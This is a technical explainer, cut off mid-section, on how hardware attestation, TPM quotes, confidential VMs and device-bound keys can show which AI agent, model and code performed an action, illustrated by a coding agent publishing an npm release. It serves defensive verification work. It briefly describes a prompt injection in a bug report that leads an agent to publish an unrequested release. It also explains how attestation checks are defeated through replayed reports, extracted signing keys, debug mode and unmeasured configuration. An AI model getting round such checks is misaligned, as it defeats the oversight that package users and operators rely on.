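# Hardware attestation and device-bound keys as evidence of which AI agent did what

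## What must be verified and what hardware can report

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or calling a web service, and ordinary software carries them out. Hardware attestation is a procedure by which a computer produces signed evidence about its hardware and the software it has loaded. A device-bound key is a private cryptographic key that secure hardware generates and, by design, never releases. Engineers developed both for laptops, phones and servers, well before AI agents were a concern. Both are relevant to agents because an online service that receives an agent's request usually has very little information about what sent it.

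Most services recognise software by a bearer secret, such as a password, token or API key, which works for anyone who holds a copy. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity. If four agents and two engineers share one key, the service's log records the key but not which of them used it. Use by a thief with a copy would look the same. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe API keys as a primary target of state-sponsored credential theft because they give lasting and often broad access.

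### A package release

Suppose a developer maintains a library on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. She asks a coding agent to fix a bug and release the fix as version 2.4.1. The agent runs on a rented cloud server. It sends her instructions and the source code to a language model, applies the changes the model proposes, runs the tests, builds an archive and uploads it. Everyone who installs the update will run that code on their own machines, so the registry's operators have good reason to care where the upload came from.

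npm already has some relevant controls. Under the scheme in GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), a maintainer can configure a package to accept releases from one specific automated build workflow, which authenticates with a short-lived credential in place of a stored token. A second control splits the release in two. With the tokens in GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), automation can only submit a version for review, and a maintainer then approves it with two-factor authentication. npm aims to end direct publishing through tokens that bypass the second factor in January 2027. The stage-only tokens are still worth stealing, since they allow their holder to deprecate versions and to move the tags that point users to a particular version.

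These measures are sensible and solve part of the registry's problem, but they don't show which model wrote the bug fix or whether somebody had altered the agent before it ran.

### The five claims

"This agent published version 2.4.1" sounds like a single claim. It contains five:

1. The machine is genuine: the agent ran on real hardware of the stated kind, and not on an emulator or a doctored server.
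2. The approved model and agent code ran on that machine.
3. This agent's key signed the upload request.
4. A named person authorised the release.
5. The recorded action is the one performed: if the log has the tests passing and a certain file going to the registry, then that happened.

Any of these can hold while others fail. A genuine server can run a modified agent. The approved agent, running on a genuine server, can follow a malicious instruction hidden in a bug report (a prompt injection) and publish a release that nobody requested. A thief who has copied the agent's key can sign an upload from another machine. The maintainer can honestly approve a release whose log lists tests that never ran.

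The registry can check part of the last claim on its own by inspecting the uploaded file, but it cannot observe what happened on the server before the upload.

A release can satisfy all five claims and still contain a serious bug, because none of them is about the quality of the code. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a sound proof of an agent's identity does not guarantee its next action.

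Not every service needs all five. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, and notes that other purposes call for different information. A service can verify that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it. Flanagan worries that identifiers built for trust will also let services link one person's activities across contexts. This would do little harm to the package's maintainers, since maintainers mostly publish under a known account anyway, but it could seriously harm someone whose agent books medical appointments or looks for a new job.

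### Hashes, signatures and certificates

All the evidence in question rests on a few cryptographic parts.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share a SHA-256 hash. If the registry has the hash of the archive the maintainer approved, it can check whether the archive it received is identical. In attestation, a measurement is a hash that a machine takes of software or data when loading it.

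Digital signatures can link a file to whoever made it, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer uses a private key to sign the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that something with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not that their content is true. Much confusion about agent identity comes from forgetting this.

The checker also has to confirm whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Certificates form chains in which a chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for the key inside an individual chip. The checker stores the maker's root key in advance and verifies each signature from there down to the chip's key. The whole chain depends on the root key, so if the maker certifies the wrong key, every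 conclusion drawn from that key is unreliable.

### The hardware

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip or firmware component that records measurements and holds keys. As the server starts, its software passes measurements to the TPM, which accumulates them in registers whose final values depend on exactly what the machine loaded and in what order. The TPM signs those values on request. A signed set of measurements is called an attestation report, and one signed by a TPM is also called a quote. The checker's request includes a nonce, a fresh random value, so that nobody can pass off an old quote as new.

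*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, states that a TPM relies on another component to supply measurements and does not collect them itself. If that component supplies a false measurement, the TPM will sign it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including, in the cloud, the provider's own system software. A confidential VM is a virtual machine run inside a TEE such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and a coding agent could run in one with little change. A TPM on its own records what the machine loaded. A TEE can also report what it loaded and is supposed to protect the program while it runs, though researchers have published several ways to defeat that protection.

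The remaining hardware is used to identify people. A possession factor is proof of identity based on holding a particular device or key, rather than knowing a password or having a certain fingerprint. A passkey is a login credential that follows the standards of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. It uses a separate key pair for each site. The site keeps the public key, and the user's device signs a challenge with the private key. Some passkeys are device-bound, while others sync between a person's phone and laptop, which is convenient but makes them weaker evidence that one particular device was present.

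Birkholz and colleagues note that with a passkey, the device checks the fingerprint or PIN and the website never receives either. The website therefore relies heavily on the device, and FIDO has its own form of attestation so that the site can find out what kind of device it is.

When the maintainer's phone signs an approval after a fingerprint check, the signature is some evidence that she was there. An agent has no fingerprint to check, so when a chip in a server signs an upload, the signature shows only that software on that server had permission to use the key. That software could be the approved agent or something else running with the same permissions.

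### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard vocabulary for remote attestation comes from the Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group's architecture document, RFC 9334, is informational and defines roles but not protocols.

The attester is the machine or component that produces signed evidence about its own state. The verifier checks that evidence and issues a result, which the relying party uses to make a decision. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier that the attester's hardware can measure and sign properly. A reference value provider gives the verifier reference values, the measurements that the approved software should produce.

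In the package example, the cloud server is the attester and npm is the relying party. Before the upload, the registry sends a nonce, and the server's hardware returns a report containing the nonce and its measurements. The registry forwards the report to a verifier, which follows the certificate chain to the chip maker, compares the measurements with the reference values and returns its finding. The registry then applies its own policy. It might accept the result for a hobby project but require more for a package with millions of users. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model. In the alternative, the passport model, the server first gets a signed result from the verifier and then presents it to the registry.

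The architecture lets one organisation fill several roles. If the company that operates the agent also runs the verifier and supplies the reference values, the registry learns only that the company's software matches what the company expects, which is close to trusting the company's own account of what it runs.

Birkholz and colleagues observe that someone with physical access to a device can attack it in ways that a remote party cannot, and that a verifier may therefore want to trust only specific machines in a secure place, rather than everything a manufacturer has made. The maintainer has never seen the server her agent runs on, but someone at the cloud provider has physical access to it.

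### Why the agent's own log is not independent evidence

An agent's signed record of its own actions can't show whether its software has been altered, though keeping one is much simpler than hardware attestation and many systems do something like it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) considers a signed, append-only record of an agent's actions, with the inputs, the outcome and the person or policy that authorised each step. Every field in it comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt. If someone swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the altered software could still write well-formed entries and sign them with the right key.

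Making the log tamper-proof prevents anyone from changing an entry later, but it doesn't ensure that the entry was true when it was recorded.

In the RATS approach, each layer measures the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure an application. The bootloader must not be able to alter the earlier code's measurement of it. Nothing measures the lowest layer, and the verifier accepts it because the manufacturer vouches for it.

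Sokolov tested an agent record together with a TPM quote, using a software emulator of a TPM and a stand-in value for the model's measurement. When Sokolov changed that value, the quote's signature remained valid but the registers no longer matched the reference, and the checker reported the mismatch. The agent's record still showed a properly authorised action. The experiment is small and proves nothing about real hardware, but it does isolate the case that matters, where the agent's record is in order but the machine is not what its operator claims.

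The reverse failure is just as possible, because a flawless attestation report doesn't show whether the maintainer wanted a release. As Sokolov concedes, hardware evidence only shifts trust, because the registry now depends on the chip vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence.

### Which identity

The word "identity" covers at least five different things in this field, and vendors are not always careful about which one they mean.

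A key's identity, the narrowest kind, lets the registry recognise that the same key signed today's upload and last week's, whoever or whatever used it. A machine's identity comes from a key and certificate in its hardware, and one machine may host hundreds of agents. A software build's identity is a hash, which is the same on every server that runs the build. A model's identity can likewise be a hash of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Otsuka and colleagues note that two deployments of the same weights share one model identity, even if different instructions make them behave quite differently. Model cards, in which developers describe their models, offer no cryptographic assurance that the model in use is the one described.

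A legal person is a human being or an organisation that a court can hold responsible. An agent is neither, so any authority it has must come from a legal person. One way to grant that authority is through a mandate, which is a statement, signed by a person, that limits what the agent may do, where and until when.

A piece of software is also distinct from any one running copy of it. Flanagan reports that participants at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco discussed how loosely existing login standards treat this difference. The difference matters more than usual for agents, because one configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous copies and an agent can start subagents. SPIFFE, a widely used framework for giving cryptographic identities to running software, does identify the individual process but, as Otsuka and colleagues put it, authenticates "the container and not the content".

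A product sold as "agent identity" may establish only one of these. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises company submissions to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It reports that Okta wants agents to have "first-class digital identities" and that GoDaddy proposes an agent naming service based on internet domain names. npm could learn from a domain name which domain owner is behind an agent, but the name by itself would not show what hardware the agent ran on or which model it used. Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the market and found no single product that covers an agent from enrolment through authorisation to accountability for its behaviour.

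Official guidance has not settled the matter either. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to link an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. They list software deployment as a possible use case, but their initial project would cover agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, which a public registry has to deal with. In November 2026, NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is its current term for AI).

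For now, then, a registry has to work out for itself what each piece of evidence is worth and whom it is relying on.

| Claim | Evidence on offer | Whom the registry must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is genuine | An attestation report signed by a hardware-held key, with a certificate chain to the chip maker | The chip maker, the verifier, and anyone with physical access to the server |
| The approved model and code ran on it | Measurements in the report that match the reference values | The layers that took the measurements, the provider of the reference values, and the verifier |
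| This agent's key signed the request | A signature on the upload, plus evidence that the key is device-bound | The maker of the hardware that holds the key, whoever registered the key as this agent's, and whoever controls which software may use it |
| A named person authorised it | A passkey approval or a signed mandate | The maker of the person's device, whoever linked the passkey to that person, and the supplier of the software that displayed the request |
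| The recorded action is the one performed | The agent's signed log, tied to a fresh attestation report; for the uploaded file, the registry's own hash of it | The developer of the code that wrote the log, and everyone trusted for the attestation report |

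## Checking the machine and the software it loaded

Suppose npm's verifier receives evidence from the cloud server trying to upload version 2.4.1. The verifier has to establish that the server is genuine hardware and that it loaded the expected software. A TPM is the older and simpler source of such evidence, and reports from confidential VMs reuse most of its ideas.

### A TPM check, step by step

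*RFC 9683*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, describes a complete TPM check for routers, switches and firewalls, and the sequence for a server is much the same. It begins with measured boot, in which each layer measures the next by hashing it, from the firmware to the bootloader to the kernel (the core of the operating system). At each step, the running software records the hash and what it belongs to in an event log, and sends the same hash to the TPM.

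The TPM has between 8 and 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each with room for a single hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which makes the TPM compute

new value = H(old value ‖ new measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. The TPM then replaces the old value with the result. One register can absorb thousands of measurements this way, and only a restart sets a boot register back to its starting value.

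Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy hash, the remainder after dividing a number by 997. The register starts at 000, and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 412, 185 and 530. Joining 000 to 412 gives 000412, whose remainder is 412. Joining 412 to 185 gives 412185, whose remainder is 424. Joining 424 to 530 gives 424530, whose remainder is 805, the final value of the register.

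| What the machine loaded | After the first | After the second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 412, bootloader 185, kernel 530 | 412 | 424 | 805 |
| The same, with an altered bootloader (186) | 412 | 425 | 808 |
| The original three, with kernel before bootloader | 412 | 769 | 498 |

With the toy hash, an intruder who loaded the altered bootloader could report the kernel's measurement as 527 instead of 530, and the register would end at 805 again. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating value. The altered bootloader also can't remove the record of itself, because the firmware measured it before it ran.

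When the verifier asks for a quote, the TPM signs the verifier's nonce together with the current register values. It signs with an attestation key that never leaves the TPM, so malware on the server can't edit a quote without invalidating the signature.

In the scheme Fedorkow and colleagues describe, the machine also has a separate identity key that proves which device is at the other end of the connection. An identity key has to sign whatever challenge it receives, so malware could use it to sign a forged quote. The attestation key avoids this problem because it signs only data structures generated by the TPM. The verifier follows both keys' certificates up to the manufacturer's root key and confirms that the two certificates contain the same serial number.

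The quote contains only the final register values, so the server also sends its event log. The log is unsigned, but the verifier can recompute the chain of hashes from its entries and compare the result with the signed registers. If they match, the log is an accurate list of what the software passed to the TPM, and the verifier can compare each entry with its reference value. The verifier should reject the machine if the signature is wrong, the nonce differs, the log doesn't reproduce the register values, an important entry has an unexpected hash, or the evidence arrives too late.

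During early boot, the same components run in the same order every time, so a vendor can publish one expected value per register and the verifier can skip the log. This stops working once the operating system is running. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a design for attesting client programs, has this problem because Linux doesn't always load kernel modules in the same order. Two servers with identical software can therefore have different values in the same register, so the verifier has to check each log entry.

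RFC 9683 doesn't cover virtual machines, but rented cloud servers usually are virtual machines. Cloud providers typically give each one a virtual TPM, implemented in software. Unless hardware protects the virtual TPM from the provider, its quotes are only as reliable as the provider.

### Reports from AMD SEV-SNP

With a confidential VM, the measuring moves into the processor. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that on AMD's chips this is done by the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same die. It assembles the VM's initial memory one page at a time, and for each page it hashes together the digest so far, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. This is the extend rule with more inputs. The final digest is the launch measurement, and loading the same code at a different address changes it.

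In a typical launch, the measurement covers the VM's firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system for start-up) and the processor's initial state. It leaves out file systems the VM mounts later and code that arrives over the network, so it doesn't cover a coding agent stored on an ordinary disk. Measuring a model's weights also takes extra steps.

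Once the VM is running, it can request an attestation report of about one kilobyte. The verifier needs several fields from this report besides the launch measurement.

The **report data** field holds 64 bytes that the VM chooses, and the Secure Processor signs them with the rest of the report. They can hold the verifier's nonce, or the hash of an encryption key so that the verifier knows the key belongs to this VM. The field has room for both a nonce and a SHA-256 hash. *Kettle* (2026), a system for attested software builds, fills it with a nonce and the hash of a build record. The signature doesn't show that the record is true.

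Leaving out the nonce can let an attacker reuse an old report. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries in SEV-SNP machines, originally put a key's hash in the report but no fresh value. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an attacker who broke into one of these VMs once could save its report and keys and use them to impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, now includes a random value from each connection in the report.

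**Debug flag.** Debug mode lets developers inspect a VM, but it removes the protection a TEE is supposed to provide. According to IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for TDX evidence, Intel's equivalent lets the host access the VM's processor state and private memory. The flag is in a separate field from the launch measurement, so a verifier that compares only measurements would accept a VM that matches its reference value even if the cloud provider can read everything in it.

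**Firmware version.** A genuine chip running old firmware may have weaknesses that attackers already know how to exploit. The attestation report lists both the firmware version now running and the version tied to the signing key. The key's version can lag after an update because AMD needs time to issue new certificates. Another field gives the oldest version the machine will roll back to. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to enforce their own minimum for the key's version.

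**Signature and certificates.** AMD's certificate chain has the usual form, with one intermediate key for each processor family. The verifier should use its own stored copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded one with a fake. It should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. A valid signature that passes these checks shows only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report, so the verifier still has to decide whether the report's contents are acceptable.

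### AMD's versioned signing key

Before SEV-SNP, each AMD chip signed its reports with one fixed key, whatever firmware it ran. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how an attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, extract the key, and forge reports showing any firmware version. To prevent this, AMD made the key depend on the firmware version.

Each chip holds a secret root seed. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255, and code fixed permanently in the chip derives the seed for version v by hashing the root seed 255 − v times:

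seed for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

Version 8 therefore gets the root seed hashed 247 times, and version 7 gets it hashed 248 times. Version 8 firmware can hash its seed once more to get the version 7 seed, but version 7 firmware would have to reverse the hash to get the version 8 seed, and nobody knows how to do that. Before handing over control, the fixed code blocks access to the root seed and erases the seeds of all newer versions.

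The chip repeats this derivation for three updatable layers (the Secure Processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode), so the final signing key reflects all three versions. AMD lets newer firmware derive older keys so that an updated machine can keep signing under its previous version for a time. The scheme depends on keeping the root seed secret, but Shen and Qin extracted it from first-generation SEV-SNP processors.

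It also depends on where the verifier looks for the version. AMD's certificate for the key contains a version signed by AMD. The attestation report also contains one, but the firmware fills it in, so compromised firmware can put any number there. Trail of Bits' audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found that WhatsApp's client relied on the number in the attestation report. An attacker with a chip on old firmware could have claimed the latest version, and the client would have accepted it even though the certificate showed the old one. Meta fixed this by checking the certificate. I expect the same mistake elsewhere, because the number in the attestation report is more convenient to read.

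### Reports from Intel TDX

Intel's TDX achieves a similar result in more steps. As Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains, the processor first produces a report on the VM. A separate program on the same machine, the quoting enclave, then confirms that the report came from that machine and signs it, producing a quote that outsiders can verify. The quoting enclave runs under SGX, Intel's older TEE for individual programs, so every TDX quote also depends on SGX.

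Intel's fields correspond roughly to AMD's. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists a measurement of the VM's initial state (MRTD), attributes including the debug setting, version numbers for the platform's firmware, and a measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs. As with AMD, the VM supplies 64 bytes of report data. A chain of certificates links the quoting enclave's key to Intel's root.

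TDX also has four run-time registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which software in the VM can extend after launch, much as it would extend a TPM's registers. According to *Attestation Report*, documentation from the confidential-computing vendor enclaive, the VM's firmware normally records configuration data in RTMR0 and the kernel, boot parameters and initial ramdisk in RTMR1. Anyone used to AMD's reports, where the launch measurement usually includes the kernel, may not realize that comparing MRTD alone on a TDX machine checks only the firmware.

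Intel lists four items for the verifier to check: the signature and certificate chain, the firmware level, the measurements, and the report data. The verifier also needs data from Intel on revoked certificates and acceptable firmware levels, and must refresh it at least every 30 days.

### What each kind of attestation covers

| Technology | What the evidence covers | Root of the signature | What it leaves out |
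|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Firmware, bootloader, kernel, and any later software that the operating system measures | The TPM's or machine's manufacturer | Anything an earlier layer failed to measure; a TPM doesn't isolate running programs |
| Intel SGX | The initial code and data of one enclave (a protected part of a program), and the key that signed it | Intel | The operating system and the rest of the program |
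| Intel TDX | A VM's initial state, four extendable registers, debug setting, firmware version | Intel | Later software that nothing in the VM records |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A VM's initial memory and processor state, debug setting, firmware version | AMD | Software that the VM loads after launch |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, including its kernel and application, and some details of the parent server | Amazon | Software on the parent server |
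| Nvidia GPU | The GPU's firmware and driver, debug setting, and whether confidential mode is on | Nvidia | The software on the main processor |

SGX suits a small program such as a key store better than a coding agent that has to run compilers and tests. With Nitro, Amazon runs the cloud, designs the isolation and signs the evidence, so a registry that distrusts Amazon gains little from that evidence. On a rented TDX or SEV-SNP server, the chip maker and the cloud provider are different companies, but the provider still has physical access to the server.

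A large language model usually runs on GPUs, which a processor's report doesn't cover by itself. A checker also needs a report from the GPU and evidence that both reports describe the same machine. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) commits to the Nvidia report in the user-data field of the TDX quote, so one Intel signature links the two reports. Before Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's service, the VMs running language models on GPUs did not verify Nvidia's attestation, a problem the auditors rated high-severity.

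*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that verifiers need separate checking code for each platform because each has its own evidence format. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats TDX and SEV-SNP on bare machines and the same two on Microsoft's Azure cloud as four separate platforms. All that code has to parse data that an attacker may have written, and a bug in the code for one platform can compromise the verifier's results for all of them. *TrustMee* proposes that the evidence identify its own checking code, which the verifier hashes and runs in a sandbox, though the verifier still has to decide whose checking code to accept.

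### Two routes to a verifier: Cohere's Model Vault

*Remote Attestation*, by the AI company Cohere, describes how customers of its hosted model service, Model Vault, check a deployment before sending it any data. The customer is the relying party and checks the vendor's server, whereas npm checks a developer's server, but the evidence works the same way in both cases. Cohere uses both attestation models that Birkholz and colleagues define.

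On AMD machines it uses the background-check model, with a proxy program on the customer's side as the verifier. The proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence, checks it against AMD's certificates and compares the measurements with an approved policy. For the GPU it relies on Nvidia's attestation service, which compares the GPU's measurements with Nvidia's signed reference values.

On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model. The deployment sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, which issues a signed token only if the measurements match the policy. The customer's proxy checks the token. Tokens are valid for a few minutes, so the customer accepts slightly older evidence than on the AMD route, where the evidence is generated in response to the customer's own nonce.

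The larger difference is whom the customer has to trust. On the AMD route, Nvidia is the only outside verifier. On the Intel route, Intel makes the processor, certifies its keys and judges the evidence. Cohere describes Intel's service as an independent verifier, but it is independent only of Cohere, not of the processor's maker. Intel also offers proof that the service runs unmodified code, but that proof consists of SGX quotes, so it also depends on trusting Intel.

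Both routes compare the measurements with policies that Cohere publishes as signed releases, so the reference values come from the vendor. Cohere says the code is open source and builds reproducibly, so that anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurements. The value of this check depends on whether someone independent does it.

### Reference values that go stale or that nobody can reproduce

A machine's measurements can stop matching their reference values even when nobody has tampered with it. UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list of what Linux systems put in each TPM register, notes that register 0 changes with a firmware update, register 1 with new memory or a new processor, register 4 with a new bootloader and register 5 when someone edits the disk's partitions. A verifier that requires fixed values for all four registers will reject untampered servers after routine maintenance,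 and its operators will be tempted to loosen the policy.

Someone has to compute a confidential VM's expected launch measurement in advance. Asad and colleagues note that this requires every component to build byte for byte the same each time. A timestamp inside a file, or a dependency without a fixed version, is enough to change the result.

WhatsApp's images did not meet this standard when Trail of Bits examined them. Meta's engineers compiled the bootloader by hand and stored it in an internal repository. The auditors concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that nobody was likely to discover. The change would have altered the measurement, but Meta would have approved and published the new one along with a legitimate update. NCC Group (2025), which also assessed the service, reports that Cloudflare keeps a log of the signed images. The log makes it harder to secretly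 give one user a different image, but it doesn't reveal what an image contains. Meta has since automated its builds, and Trail of Bits considers the problem partly resolved.

AMD lets a verifier avoid keeping a long list of hashes. A VM's owner can sign a block containing the expected measurement, and the Secure Processor then completes the launch only if the actual measurement matches. Later reports include a hash of the owner's key, so the verifier can keep a list of trusted signers instead of a list of images. This is easier to maintain, but the verifier has to rely on the signer's judgement about every image.

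### Old firmware and permissive settings

A quote can be authentic and still come from a machine with known weaknesses. The documentation for Intel's verification library defines separate results for a quote that passes on a fully patched platform, on an out-of-date platform, and on a platform whose hardware settings may expose the software to attack. A registry has to decide in advance how to handle each result, and it would be a mistake to accept every quote that passes.

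The firmware information can also be out of date. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found that when a cloud provider patches the microcode of a running machine, quotes don't reflect the change until the quoting enclave restarts. Nothing notifies the VM that it should request a new quote, either then or after the provider moves it to another machine. The customer has to trust the provider to keep the platform current, which is part of what attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

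The verifier also needs to check the VM's settings. WhatsApp's client rejected VMs in debug mode, but Trail of Bits found that it didn't check several other protections, including one that stops the host from viewing the VM's encrypted memory. Meta replied that its kernel did not yet support the remaining settings. Checking the debug flag is simple but easy to forget, because developers need debug mode while testing. A verifier that still accepts debug mode in production will approve machines whose memory the host can access.

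### Changes after loading

Every measurement described so far records software at the moment it loads. WhatsApp's VMs read some configuration files after the hardware took its measurement, and Trail of Bits found that an insider could use one of these files to run malicious code inside the VM. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the available hardware to the operating system, which a malicious host could have used to reach protected memory. Attestation would have succeeded in both cases. Meta now validates the configuration strictly and verifies the tables during boot.

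Engineers can close gaps like these by measuring or validating the missing input. Changes to a program while it runs are much harder to detect. If an attacker exploits a bug to take over the agent's process, the launch measurement stays the same. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because it shows only that the machine signed the report a moment ago. The launch measurement in that report may be weeks old.

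Linux can extend the record past start-up with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measures each program as it launches. Software in a TDX machine can use the run-time registers in a similar way. Both record files when they load and don't cover what happens in memory afterwards. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous attestation of running processes out of scope and describe it as a problem many researchers are still working on.

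Even the load-time record is difficult to use with a coding agent. The agent fetches dependencies, writes scripts and runs tests, and no one can publish a reference value for a script it has just written. If the registry required a reference value for every file that ran, it would have to reject almost any real build. It could instead require fixed values for the kernel, the agent program and its standard tools, and require the agent to run everything else in a separate VM that has no access to the agent's keys.

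## Checking which model and agent code ran

A server can pass every hardware check and still run the wrong model. A confidential VM's launch measurement usually covers only the start-up files, and the server loads the language model's weights afterwards. If nothing hashes the weights, npm's verifier receives the same report whether the agent used the approved model, a cheaper one or a sabotaged one. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an agent can hold correctly issued identity certificates while running a compromised model.

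A coding agent's behaviour depends on more than the model's weights, so attestation should also measure its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's), its tools, the program that runs it, and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task). Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities in this configuration, because an attacker can inject text into a prompt or abuse a tool without changing the model.

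For each component, the agent's operator has to choose how much to measure:

| Component | Strict choice | Looser choice | What can still change under the strict choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash every weight file once it is in protected memory | Record the model's name | Sampling settings and reasoning mode, unless the operator hashes them too |
| Adapters | Hash each adapter file | Hash only the base model | Which adapter answers a given request, unless the evidence names it |
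| System prompt | Hash the exact text | Hash a template with blanks | Everything the agent adds to the conversation later, such as files and search results |
| Tools | Hash each tool's code | Record the tools' names and addresses | The data that tools return, and the behaviour of remote services |
| Agent code | Hash the program, its libraries and its configuration | Hash only a wrapper around the agent | Scripts the agent writes or downloads while it works |

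If the system prompt is measured strictly, even correcting a typo changes its hash, and the registry will reject the agent until someone approves the new value. Measuring only the fixed text of a template avoids this, but then whatever fills the blanks is unmeasured, and a blank that accepts free text can hold new instructions. The operator can keep the prompt secret by publishing only its hash, which the registry can check against the hash of a prompt an auditor has read.

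### Hashing the weights

In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) ran a small image classifier in an Intel SGX enclave. Their code linked the model to its input and output, and the hardware signed the result. Starting the enclave took 32 seconds, but producing the attestation took under 7 milliseconds. This kind of evidence, called a property attestation, covers a relationship such as "this model produced this output from this input" as well as the state of a machine.

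*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models, using an Intel TDX machine and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The evidence for a single reply includes hashes of the question, the model, the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers for the model) and the reply, along with the GPU's own attestation. Software inside the confidential VM computes the hashes once the files are in protected memory, so the cloud provider can't swap a file after it is hashed and before it is used.

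The hash of the weights is only as reliable as the software that computed it. Intel's signature covers the VM's launch measurement, which identifies that software, but the evidence about the weights comes from the software itself. A registry with no reference value for the VM's image can't rely on the weight hash, since any program can put any number in the report data.

Hashing a large file is slow. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a 15 GB model, measurement took 27 seconds, most of it for hashing, and the time to answer one prompt rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. When they hashed the model once for a session of 50 prompts, the total time rose only from 227 to 256 seconds. That is an overhead of 12.8% relative to the run without measurement, though they report 11.4% because they divide by the longer time. At the same speed, hashing a 150 GB model would take about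 four and a half minutes, which is acceptable once at start-up but not for every prompt. Hashing only once means trusting the VM to keep the weights intact in memory afterwards.

Operators also often serve a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The copy's hash differs from the original's, so a registry that has approved only the original will reject it. A measured program can solve this by converting the model itself and attesting both hashes. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this for the same Llama model in 813 seconds, compared with 774 without measurement. They can also attest that a model was fine-tuned on a particular dataset, and a verifier can chain such records.

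A hash identifies a model but doesn't show how good it is. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*, 2025) therefore run the evaluation inside the TEE. The TEE loads the model, the auditor's code and the test questions, runs the test, and publishes an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of all three. When a user later sends a prompt, a new attestation links the reply to the model and its score. The model's owner and the auditor don't have to show each other their files.

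The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves without a GPU and processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead relative to GPU inference as 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary processor. They expect GPUs with confidential-computing support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

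Memory limits also forced them to use a quantised model, and they suggest that auditing the quantised copy can stand in for auditing the full model. This suggestion deserves some caution, because the copy in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the higher-precision model scored 58.9%. A different context size explains part of the gap.

### Omega: measuring the whole stack

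In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) built Omega, a system that measures the agent, its model, its adapters and the GPU together. Omega runs many agents in one SEV-SNP VM connected to an H100 in confidential mode, because a separate confidential VM for each agent would take about 18 seconds to boot, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 such VMs per server.

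Inside the VM, the design uses AMD's privilege levels to separate three layers. A small trusted monitor has the highest privilege and runs a virtual TPM. The platform software has the next highest and includes an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their requests to use tools. The agents and the model server have the lowest privilege and can't access the memory of the layers above.

The attestation follows these layers, so that slow measurements happen only once:

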